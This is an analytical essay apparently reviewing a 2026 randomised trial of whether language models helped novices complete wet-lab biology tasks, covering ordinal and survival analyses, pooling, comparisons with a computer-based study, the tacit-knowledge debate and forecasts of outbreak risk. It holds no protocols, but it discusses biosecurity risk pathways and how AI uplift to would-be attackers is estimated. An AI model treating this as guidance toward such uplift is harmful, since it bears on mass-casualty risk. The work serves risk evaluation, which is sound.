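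Reducing an ordinal outcome to yes or no can lose a lot of information. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* cites an estimate that this raises the variance of the odds ratio by 25% to 50%, so a trial would need 25% to 50% more participants for the same precision. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* reanalysed a large head injury trial whose yes-or-no result was not significant. Using the full scale made the result highly significant and gave as much information as a yes-or-no analysis with two to two and a half times as many patients.

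Recording how far each participant gets can help even more when few finish. Suppose 40% of participants never start a task, 25% start but get no further, 20% stop at the next stage, 10% stop at the one after, and 5% finish. If AI multiplies the odds of getting past every stage by the same amount, a trial that uses all five categories needs about a sixth as many participants to detect the effect as one that counts only finishers.

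That condition is hard to meet in laboratory work. Laboratory steps also differ from the levels of a recovery scale, where severe disability is a better result than death whether or not the patient improves further. A half-finished experiment is usually worth little in itself and matters mainly as a sign that the person might have finished.

### Milestones

The simplest way to give credit for partial progress is to set a second, easier pass mark in advance. Active Site set one such milestone for each task. For cell culture, it was keeping the cells healthy through the first of three rounds of growth. For assembling DNA, it was making one acceptable molecule instead of two perfect ones. The table compares the milestone results that Hong and colleagues report with the number of people who completed each task.

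| Task | Milestone, internet-only arm | Milestone, AI arm | P value for milestone | Completed, internet-only arm | Completed, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 (64.5%) | 58 (75.3%) | 0.099 | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 (23.7%) | 22 (28.6%) | 0.307 | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 10 (13.2%) | 10 (13.0%) | 0.607 | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 (9.2%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.084 | 5 | 8 |

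The AI arm was ahead on three milestones and level on the fourth, but none of the differences is significant. The milestones added little information because they came late in each task. In cell culture, 107 people reached the milestone and 95 of them completed the task, so only 12 got that far without finishing. In DNA assembly, 113 of the 153 participants reached neither the milestone nor the end of the task, and the milestone can't distinguish those who nearly reached it from those who never began.

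The virus milestone has a different problem. It doesn't reliably measure how far people got, because they could complete the task without reaching it. In the AI arm, at least four people did so, since 14 completed the task and only 10 reached the milestone. The milestone measured how many cells had taken up the DNA, while success depended on the amount of virus, and the team had lowered the pass mark only for the amount of virus.

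### How long success took

A trial can also record when each person succeeded. Someone who finished in week three and someone who finished in week eight count the same in a success rate, but their times differ.

Statisticians use a survival curve to show the share of people who have not yet succeeded on each day. ("Survival" comes from trials in which the event is death.) The curve includes people who never finish, whereas averaging the finishers' times would be misleading because it leaves them out. Suppose ten people start, and one succeeds at the end of week one. The curve drops to 90%. In week two, one person leaves without succeeding, so eight are still trying. If two of those eight succeed at the end of week three, three quarters of them remain, and the curve falls to 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5%. The person who left counts in the calculation only until they leave.

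The restricted mean time is the area under this curve up to a fixed limit. If nobody else in the example succeeds by week eight, the area is one week at 100%, two weeks at 90% and five weeks at 67.5%, which adds up to about 6.2 weeks. This is the average time people spent without success, counting eight weeks for anyone who had not succeeded by then.

For cell culture at Active Site, the restricted mean time to success was 39.3 days in the internet-only arm and 33.3 days in the AI arm, out of a possible 53.2. The finding that success came about six days earlier with AI (interval 1.0 to 11.1 days) comes from this difference.

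Everyone who never succeeded is counted at the full 53.2 days, so the six-day difference doesn't mean that a typical successful person was six days faster. Ignoring dropouts, the figures imply that successful people finished around day 28 in the internet-only arm and day 24 in the AI arm. On that rough calculation, about three and a half of the six days come from the AI arm's extra successes, which the success rates had already shown. The rest comes from successful people finishing sooner.

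The same method adds almost nothing when success is rare. For the primary outcome, the restricted means were 51.9 and 52.0 days out of a possible 53.0, because nearly everyone contributed the maximum. The differences for the DNA, virus and RNA tasks were all under a day and a half, and their intervals included zero.

The choice of method can matter too. For pipetting, the restricted means differed by 3.3 days, with a P value of 0.36, but another common method, the log-rank test, gave 0.016. The log-rank test compares the arms each time somebody succeeds, so it was sensitive to the many people who passed within the first few days, when the AI arm was ahead. The restricted mean gives more weight to those who never passed, since each of them can add more than 50 days. The two tests measure different things, which is another reason to choose one in advance. (The log-rank test was also one-sided,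 which explains part of the gap.)

### Putting the steps in order

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps to capture progress that the milestones did not measure. They recorded the furthest step each person reached and analysed these results with a proportional-odds model.

The model considers every place where a line could be drawn across the scale. For each line, it compares the odds of getting at least that far in the two arms:

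log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b × (1 if in the AI arm, 0 if not)

Each step has its own aₖ, which reflects how hard that step is to reach, but all steps share the same b. The model therefore assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching each step by the same amount. That amount, e raised to the power b, is called the common odds ratio.

The next table shows an invented task with two versions of the AI arm. In the first, AI helps throughout. In the second, it helps people begin but does not change how many finish.

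| Reached at least this step | Internet-only arm | AI arm, help throughout | Odds ratio | AI arm, help mostly at the start | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 50% | 75% | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Halfway | 25% | 50% | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| Finished | 10% | 25% | 3 | 10% | 1 |

In the first version, the assumption holds exactly and the common odds ratio of 3 describes the whole task. In the second, the model averages the three odds ratios and gives about 2.3. With 100 people per arm, the P value would be well below 0.01, even though no more people finished with AI than without it.

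Long and colleagues show that that P value would be valid even when the assumption fails, because if AI had no effect at all, every odds ratio would equal 1 and the assumption would hold automatically. It would be correct to conclude from the test that AI changed something, but a mistake to read 2.3 as the improvement in the odds of finishing. In a brain surgery trial they cite, the common odds ratio was favourable, but there was some sign that surgery left more patients in a vegetative state or severely disabled. They recommend publishing the full distribution of results and plotting the separate odds ratios, so that readers can judge whether one number is a fair summary. They advise against first testing the assumption and then choosing a method based on the result, which raised the false positive rate from 5% to 8% in their simulation.

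Active Site's figures allow a partial check of the assumption that AI helped equally all the way through. For cell culture, the odds ratio is about 1.7 at the milestone and 1.8 at completion, which fits the assumption well. For assembling DNA, it is about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at completion, which doesn't support the assumption, although the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the reversal. *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes*, a review of COVID-19 trials, suggests that gaps between the common odds ratio and the odds ratio for survival may partly reflect how few patients died. When hardly anyone reaches the last category, the common odds ratio mostly measures what happened in the others.

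### What does leading on 21 of 22 steps show?

The AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Modelling each task separately gave posterior probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further. These probabilities combine the data with assumptions made beforehand about which effects are plausible. Because those assumptions were weak, the probabilities correspond roughly to one-sided P values between 0.19 and 0.04. The evidence was therefore fairly strong for one task and quite weak for another.

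The AI arm's lead on 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are far from independent. If they were independent coin tosses, one chosen arm would lead on 21 or more only about once in 180,000 trials. But everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also been counted at the first four. If ten more people in one arm start a task, that arm will probably still be ahead several steps later, even if AI gives no further help. If the same arm always led on every step of a task, there would be only four coin tosses, one per task, and the AI arm would win all four by chance one time in 16. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the same people attempted all the tasks.

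The number of steps also depends partly on how researchers choose to divide the work. Active Site writes in its online summary that the AI arm led on 16 of 17 steps. Splitting a stage in two can add another lead to the count without adding any participants.

Ten of the 22 steps involve no laboratory result. Four record that participants said they had started a task, three that they had requested materials, and three that the request included the right ones. Another four record completion of the tasks themselves, which the main results already cover. For the virus task, the analysis also replaced the original milestone, on which the arms had tied, with a much lower pass mark on the same measurement, on which the AI arm led. A lower mark is a sensible way to detect earlier progress, but readers who see only that the AI arm led on 21 steps won't know that a tie was replaced.

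### Combining the tasks

Another way to learn more from a trial with few successes is to combine the tasks. The crudest method is to add up the successes. Across all five tasks, the AI arm had 150 successes out of a possible 385 (39%) and the internet-only arm had 129 out of a possible 380 (34%), a ratio of 1.15. This method counts success at pipetting the same as success at producing a virus. Analysing each task separately avoids that problem, but some estimates are then based on only a handful of successes.

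Partial pooling estimates a separate effect for each task, along with the average effect and how much the tasks differ from it. It then pulls each task's estimate towards the average. The estimate moves only a little for a task with many successes, such as cell culture, and further for a task with few, where the data are less informative. Hong and colleagues also allowed for some participants being more skilled than others on every task.

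For a typical task of this kind, their statistical model estimates that the success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it. The model gives a 95% probability that this ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, meaning that AI helps.

The "typical" risk ratio of 1.42 is higher than the crude 1.15 partly because risk ratios depend on how hard the task is. When 78% of people succeed without AI, as they did at pipetting, the ratio can't exceed 1.29 even if everyone with AI succeeds. If AI multiplied the odds of success by 1.6 on every task, the risk ratio would be about 1.1 for pipetting and 1.5 for measuring RNA. A ratio of 1.42 therefore doesn't mean that people with AI completed 42% more tasks.

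The model also gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks (interval 0.69 to 2.35), although one fewer person did so in the AI arm. Nine successes carry little information, so the estimate depends mainly on the results for individual tasks, most of which favoured AI.

What does the interval for a typical task rule out? If the model is right, AI is unlikely to have multiplied success by more than about 2.6. A doubling is still possible, and so are no effect and a loss of a quarter. The limit also applies to the ratio and not to the number of extra people who succeed. On a task with a 20% base rate, multiplying by 2.6 would raise success to 52%, which would be a very large gain. (By coincidence, the primary outcome's confidence interval also ends at 2.62. The two intervals measure different things.)

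Even this upper limit is uncertain. To predict the effect on a new task, the model has to estimate how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, and it has data on only five. One was a warm-up, and another was open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture. The five are not a random sample of laboratory work, so the "typical task" means one that resembles these. With so few tasks, the prediction also depends more on the model's assumptions.

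Hong and colleagues fitted four versions of their model and chose between them by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. Among the versions that allowed for individual skill, the one that pooled the tasks scored −309.0 and the one that treated them separately scored −310.8 (higher is better). This difference is small compared with the gap to the versions without individual skill, which scored about −364, so the data barely support pooling over separate effects. The overall estimate was similar in all four versions, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

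The team chose this analysis after unblinding, when it already knew that the AI group was ahead on four of five tasks, so pooling was very likely to give a positive estimate. The 1.42 figure is a reasonable summary of which way the results lean, but it shouldn't replace the result of the planned analysis.

The trial's estimate of a roughly 1.4-fold improvement is easy to misread. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes it as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the statistical model behind the estimate used data on whether people completed whole tasks, not on intermediate steps.

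### Would the people who got further have finished?

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually than those who fail early. This is plausible, since people have to start a task before they can finish it, and eight weeks is a short time to learn one. In cell culture, the AI arm kept its lead, with nine more people at the milestone and 11 more at the end.

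In the DNA assembly task, by contrast, 22 people in the AI arm and 18 in the internet-only arm reached the milestone of making one acceptable molecule. Of these, 12 in the AI arm and 14 in the internet-only arm went on to complete the task. Chance would produce a gap in success rates at least this wide, in this direction, about 11% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that AI users were worse at the last stage, but it does show that a lead near the end of a task can disappear.

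A large lead in progress can produce many extra finishers or few, partly because the steps aren't equally hard. Asking for materials takes a few minutes, whereas making two error-free molecules can take weeks of repeated attempts. Suppose 20% of people without AI reach the last step and half of them pass it, so that 10% finish. With AI, 40% reach the last step. If the extra people who get there are as able as the others, 20% will finish, which is ten more per hundred than without AI. But if they got there only because a chatbot helped them with the planning, and just one in ten of them can do the last step, 12% will finish, which is two more per hundred.

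Starting a task may not be a sign of ability. A chatbot can produce a confident-sounding plan within seconds, so its user may feel ready to begin while someone still reading articles does not. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm made its first requests for DNA materials sooner but did not request the right ones any sooner. Starting early can help if it gives people more time to learn from mistakes, but they may spend that time on an approach that cannot work.

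A step can also look complete when it isn't. The trial recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right DNA materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found from laboratory notebooks that only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt. Many had ordered several options that happened to include the correct ones. Errors like this affect the comparison if they are more common in one arm, and a tool that makes it easy to generate long lists could make them more common in the AI arm.

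*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier. A text-based tool should help most with planning and ordering, so a scale with many of these steps will tend to favour AI even when the hands-on work is unchanged.

The results at Active Site therefore support only the claim that AI probably helped novices get somewhat further, with the best evidence in cell culture. They don't show how many more people would have finished with extra time. METR's essay on the trial similarly distinguishes signs of help at individual steps from a significant effect on the whole sequence.

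A future trial could make partial progress more informative by using fewer steps and checking each one against a physical result. The team could also decide in advance how much value to give each step. Long and colleagues discuss assigning values to categories in this way, but acknowledge that the values are partly subjective. For example, a security agency might give no credit for ordering materials and a great deal for a working product, while a teacher might value both.

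The most direct test would be to keep the laboratory open for another four weeks and let everyone in both arms continue under the same rules. The organisers could then count how many of the people who were part-way through at week eight had finished by week twelve. They would still compare the full arms, which would keep the benefit of randomisation, and they would learn which early steps predict success.

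## Why did AI help less at the bench than on written tasks?

In February 2026, the month Active Site published its trial, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, published a study of novices answering biology questions on a computer. Novices with AI models did far better than those without. The models were much the same mid-2025 ones used in Active Site's trial.

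### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had two groups of participants. Ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, worked through 206 questions over two months. They alternated between having language models and having only the internet, and two people attempted most of the questions. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task each, with or without the models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

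The internet-only condition resembled Active Site's. Participants could search the web but had to use a version of Google's results page without AI summaries. The study's software logged every request to its own models but couldn't detect chatbot use on another device. The researchers thought cheating was unlikely, because most people answering the written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers.

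Accuracy was about 5% among novices without models and just over 17% among those with them, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold difference. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) overstates this difference because it is an odds ratio. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of questions. On one set about virology problems, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without models. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, although the experts had at most half an hour per question.

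The exception was a long virology task, on which people without models scored 58% and people with them 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suggest that this left people to interpret the literature rather than find it. If so, much of the models' advantage elsewhere came from finding information. Only 15 people attempted the task, so this is weak evidence at best.

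### How large is the gap?

The two studies had very different success rates, so odds ratios are the easiest way to compare them. The bench figures in this table are calculated from the number of people who succeeded in each arm of Active Site's trial.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based questions | 5% | 17% | 4.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |
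| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.9) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.7 (0.7 to 4.1) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.6 (0.5 to 5.3) |

The gap between the bench and computer results is clearest for assembling DNA. If AI had helped as much there as it did on the computer, about 37 people in the AI arm would have succeeded instead of 12. For cell culture, the gap is also larger than chance would usually produce (P = 0.04). So few people succeeded at the virus and RNA tasks that the true effect could be almost as large as on the computer, or there could be no effect.

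Safety filters don't explain the gap. The models in Active Site's trial ran without them, while the filters stayed on in the computer-based study. About 90% of participants who had models in that study showed no sign of trouble with the filters.

Time might explain some of the difference. With a model, people can find in a minute what takes an hour with a search engine. That is a large advantage on a 90-minute question, but a smaller one over eight weeks. However, people in the computer-based study who didn't have models mostly stopped improving well before their time ran out, so more hours alone might not have helped them much.

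### The case for tacit knowledge

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. *From Protocol to Pipette* interprets the two studies this way, arguing that models already perform near or above expert level at retrieving knowledge and reasoning about it, while dexterity and familiarity with equipment remain barriers. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that people may learn to keep cells uncontaminated or judge their health better by watching someone than by reading. Participants in both arms of their trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

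The YouTube result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey compared YouTube with each language model separately. The AI arm could choose among models from three companies, which split its votes for AI. Participants in that arm also used language models more than any single website. The survey shows that people in both arms found video useful, but not that the models were useless.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether people who searched YouTube more often were more likely to succeed at cell culture. One standard deviation more searching was associated with 1.6 times the odds of success in the internet-only arm (interval 0.99 to 2.67) and 1.1 times the odds in the AI arm (0.52 to 2.30). The difference between the arms could easily be chance (P = 0.38), though it is what we would expect if a chatbot partly replaced the videos.

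The results for individual tasks fit the tacit knowledge explanation poorly. The AI arm had its largest lead in cell culture, a hands-on task, and fell behind on assembling DNA, which begins with a problem participants could solve entirely on a computer. If the models' main weakness were teaching physical skills, they should have helped least with tasks like cell culture.

### How hard is laboratory know-how to acquire?

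Specialists disagree about how much of a barrier inexperience is. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle and sense memory. On this view, AI risk assessments that ignore such skills omit something important.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take the opposite view. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their co-authors at SecureBio warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on novices' inexperience. They estimate that people can learn skills such as cell culture in days and become competent within a few weeks (quoted in Turner 2026, *October 2026 links*). They add that imperfect technique can still give usable results.

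Active Site's trial supports this estimate for cell culture, though it suggests progress is slower without a teacher. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only arm by day 45. These participants worked half days and divided their time among several tasks, so they spent much less than a month of full-time work on cell culture. The virus task supports the estimate less, because fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at it.

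Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" includes. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs criticises narrow definitions of the term, arguing that written protocols always need adapting because water, equipment and local expertise differ between laboratories. A user may therefore be unable to make a model's good step-by-step instructions work in a particular laboratory. In one small example at Los Alamos, ChatGPT referred to a red button that did not exist.

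The historical evidence comes from much larger projects. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes an oral history project on the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues that know-how was a bigger barrier than access to materials and technology, because both have ordinary commercial uses. This is good evidence about state programmes, but it can't show how quickly one person can learn to grow cells in a well-equipped laboratory. Active Site's trial measured how well beginners learned separate skills, but not whether anyone could adapt a whole project to a new place.

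### Did novices get the best out of the models?

Another explanation is that the models had the right knowledge but novices didn't know how to get it out of them. The clearest evidence comes from the computer-based study, in which researchers also gave the questions directly to the models. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using models. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%.

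This comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, because it uses the highest-scoring model on most sets of questions, and they couldn't know in advance which model that would be. Even so, they could often have done better by giving a good model the question and copying its answer. About 80% of those with models asked for direct answers, but 83% also tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is normally a good habit, but someone who knows less than the model may replace correct answers with wrong ones.

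Novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 28% while the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers suggest that a long exchange with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. However, this exception may not mean much, because some participants found the questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting answers early as a result.

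At the bench, novices had to work out what information the model needed and keep supplying it as the work went on, rather than paste in the whole task and copy the answer. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions using the correct technical terms, which a novice may not know. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, suggests that a small group of skilled users gets much more out of models than most people, who ask what they would once have typed into Google.

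Participants in Active Site's AI arm sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though judging cells by eye was an important part of the work. That figure may be too high, because the records covered only OpenAI's and Google's models, so anyone who sent images only to Claude would have been counted as never uploading one.

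### Did heavier users do better?

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in the cell culture results that heavier users of the models did better, as would be expected if the main problem was too little use. One standard deviation more text per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73), and one standard deviation more images with 0.95 times the odds (0.59 to 1.52). They conclude that the data are evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success.

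The data are too imprecise to rule out such a link. The interval for text includes odds nearly three times as high for heavier users. Struggling participants may also have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. And the amount of text people typed and read doesn't measure whether they asked good questions. A trial could avoid these problems by randomly assigning half of its AI arm to receive extra training, since the two halves would then differ in ability and motivation only by chance.

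Between weeks 2 and 8 of the trial, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that the models would have helped. Frustration and effort were similar in both arms, so Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to shortcomings of the models, not to the difficulty of the work.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but there are others. Only participants in the AI arm could be disappointed by a chatbot, while those in the other arm, when they got stuck, could imagine that one would have solved the problem. The work also changed over the eight weeks, and by the end many participants were struggling with the later tasks, so when they gave their opinions in week 8 they may have had a different kind of help in mind than in week 2.

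People are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In the computer-based study, participants with models expressed more frustration than those without, despite scoring much higher. Asked what kind of help was most useful, they most often named explanations and finding information, and only 12% named spotting errors. But after using software to classify participants' notes, the researchers concluded that correcting major errors might explain the gains better.

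### When the models gave wrong advice

The chatbot transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for at least one task, assembling DNA. The models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and Hong and colleagues found that they frequently got both wrong. For cell culture, participants in Active Site's trial could get usable step-by-step instructions.

Finding all the bad advice in eight weeks of conversations is difficult. METR lists it among the unsolved problems of running such trials, because someone has to search hundreds of pages for errors that a novice may not have noticed. In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues narrowed the search to one planning step, in which participants chose DNA fragments from a list. The step was essential to the task, and the fragments each person used were easy to verify from laboratory notebooks. The team also expected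 that a model could answer correctly if the user supplied enough context.

In the original analysis, participants passed if their request included the right fragments, even alongside several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead scored the fragments and method each participant recorded for their last attempt.

| Stage reached in the AI arm | Original scoring | Scoring from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
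| Started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not scored | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The new scoring changes where most people seem to have failed. In the AI arm, 65 people did not succeed at this task. In the original analysis, 44 of them had the right materials and then failed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 17 had a workable plan on their last attempt and still failed. Another 31 used the wrong fragments or method, and 17 never requested materials.

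This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, so the physical work was hard. But a novice with perfect technique would also have failed with the wrong fragments. For this task, it is mostly wrong to say that the models supplied the knowledge and the novices lacked the physical skill to use it.

### Why 41% is not a measure of uplift

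The 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample of the AI arm. They may have been better at reasoning, more careful or more persistent than the others, and those qualities would also help in the laboratory. If the organisers had given everyone the right plan, the success rate might have been well below 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the rate as possibly "as high as" 41%. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, and its interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

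Scoring only the last attempt may also misclassify some failures. Someone might have started with the right fragments, made a mistake in the laboratory, blamed the plan and switched to the wrong fragments. The new scoring would count this as a planning failure, even though the first mistake was in the hands-on work.

The published figures on planning mistakes also cover only the AI arm. Without the same figures for the internet-only arm, we can't tell whether using a model made a workable plan more likely. Choosing the wrong fragments also doesn't prove that a model recommended them, since a participant could have misread good advice.

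By a rough estimate, better advice might have put the AI arm ahead on this task. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, compared with 14 in the internet-only arm. If only one in five of those who used an unworkable plan had succeeded with a good one, the total would still have been about 18.

Even if twice as many people had assembled the DNA, the primary outcome probably still wouldn't have been significant. If the number completing all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from four to about eight, and the AI arm needed 13.

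Mak, who worked on the reanalysis, is also an author of SecureBio's essay against relying on tacit knowledge, and the team chose to study a step where it expected models to be useful. The counts are based on what participants recorded in their notebooks, so the team's position doesn't make them wrong. But the result applies to one step of one task, and physical work might cause more trouble at other steps.

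### Wrong answers, poor questions and newer models

Poor questions and wrong answers are hard to separate. An expert would have given the model all the relevant sequences and noticed an implausible reply, while a novice might leave out half the information and trust the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Some of the bad advice therefore came from vague questions that the models answered anyway.

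Novices' trust in the answers made this worse. In the computer-based study, participants who used models and said they were completely confident were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer there affected only one question, but a wrong choice at the start of a laboratory attempt could waste every later step, and the participant might not find out until the end. If a task requires five correct decisions and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, a novice who follows all its advice will get all five right only about a third of the time.

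Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and suggest that future trials could therefore find more uplift. This is plausible for assembling DNA, where bad planning stopped many people before they reached the steps that depend on technique.

Newer models still struggle with more open-ended decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from the older LAB-Bench, tested whether AI agents could decide what to do next when given the records of 20 real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable alternative.

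The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. A novice whose experiment has just failed faces a similar decision, and usually doesn't know enough to give the model such a hint.

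## What can a trial result say about risk?

A trial can show how many more novices complete a laboratory task when they have a language model. Governments and AI companies want to know how much the model raises the chance of a catastrophe. Calculating that from a trial result requires estimates of several things that no trial has measured.

### From the laboratory to an attack

| Step towards harm | What Active Site's trial contributes |
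|---|---|
| Someone decides to cause mass harm | Nothing, since the participants were paid volunteers |
| They get a model that will help them | Nothing, since the models ran without their safety filters |
| They obtain materials and a place to work | Nothing, since the organisers supplied both |
| They learn the separate laboratory skills | Success rates with and without AI |
| They combine those skills in one project with a dangerous organism | Indirect evidence, since people who lack the skills can't do this |
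| They release the organism and it spreads | Nothing |

If AI doubled the success rate at learning the skills and changed nothing else, it would double the expected number of successful attacks by novices. It would not affect laboratory accidents or attacks by trained biologists. The doubling would add few successful attacks if almost everyone failed at another step.

The risk also depends on how many people try. An extra success for every hundred novices is far too small a gain for a trial of 153 people to detect. If only five people in the world were trying, that gain would hardly change the risk, but if a thousand were trying, it would mean ten more people with the skills. The trial's evidence against a large gain is therefore more reassuring to someone who thinks very few people would ever try.

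### Is the trial's estimate too low or too high?

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Biology-specific AI systems have appeared since the trial, and other developers may build easier interfaces or connect models to automated laboratory equipment. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, similarly writes in the essay for METR that people can take months to build such tools around a model and learn to use them, so a trial run soon after a model's release may understate how much the model will eventually help.

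A trial also measures an average, but an attack needs only one capable person. Suppose AI turns failure into success for one novice in 200. A group of 77 would have a 68% chance of including no such novice, and the trial would then show no benefit.

Other features of the trial could make it overstate the help a real attacker would get. An attacker would usually face safety filters, which the trial's models lacked. The participants could also ask for anything in the stock list and work in the open. Good advice would help an attacker less if they couldn't get the materials or couldn't use the equipment without attracting attention.

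Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Righetti leaves the question open and argues that trials should be one source of evidence among several, even if they are the best one.

### What 77 forecasters expected

The steps that the trial didn't measure have to be judged, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected such judgements in a companion survey. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the results. Before the trial's results were known, the researchers asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices in each arm would succeed at all three core tasks.

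| | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

(The gains and ratios here compare the group medians, so they may differ from what a typical member of each group expected.)

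The median forecast for the internet-only arm may have been right, because the trial's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The forecast for the AI arm was far too high. If the true rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in only about 0.4% of trials.

The superforecasters came closest on both arms, and the virologists were furthest off. Yet the virologists expected a gain of about 10 points, not much more than the superforecasters' 8, and the smallest proportional gain of any group in the table. They mainly overestimated what beginners can do without AI. Experts may forget how hard the work was when they started, or they may be used to supervised students.

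The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters to check how much the medians depended on who took part, and the same order appeared in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, but up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one, and none of their four tests of differences between groups was significant. This is too little evidence to conclude that policymakers should ask superforecasters instead of virologists.

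### What the result did to estimates of outbreak risk

The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

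The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, which makes the change harder to interpret. Someone who had answered 1% might have lowered their estimate after learning that most people's answers were lower. Parry and colleagues report that the estimates moved closer together, and they attribute this to both the trial and the shared forecasts. A cleaner test would have shown half of the forecasters only the trial's result.

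The survey then asked forecasters to imagine repeating the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if the AI arm's success rate stayed at about 5%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% of the AI arm succeeded compared with 5% of the internet-only arm, a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

A fivefold rise in novices' success slightly more than doubles the estimated risk. All three answers roughly fit a formula in which 0.2 percentage points of risk don't depend on novices' success and another 0.1 points grow in proportion to it. The formula gives a risk of 0.7% (0.2 + 0.5) at five times the current success rate and 1.2% at ten times. On this reading, about a third of the current risk depends on what novices can do, and the rest comes from sources such as accidents and trained attackers.

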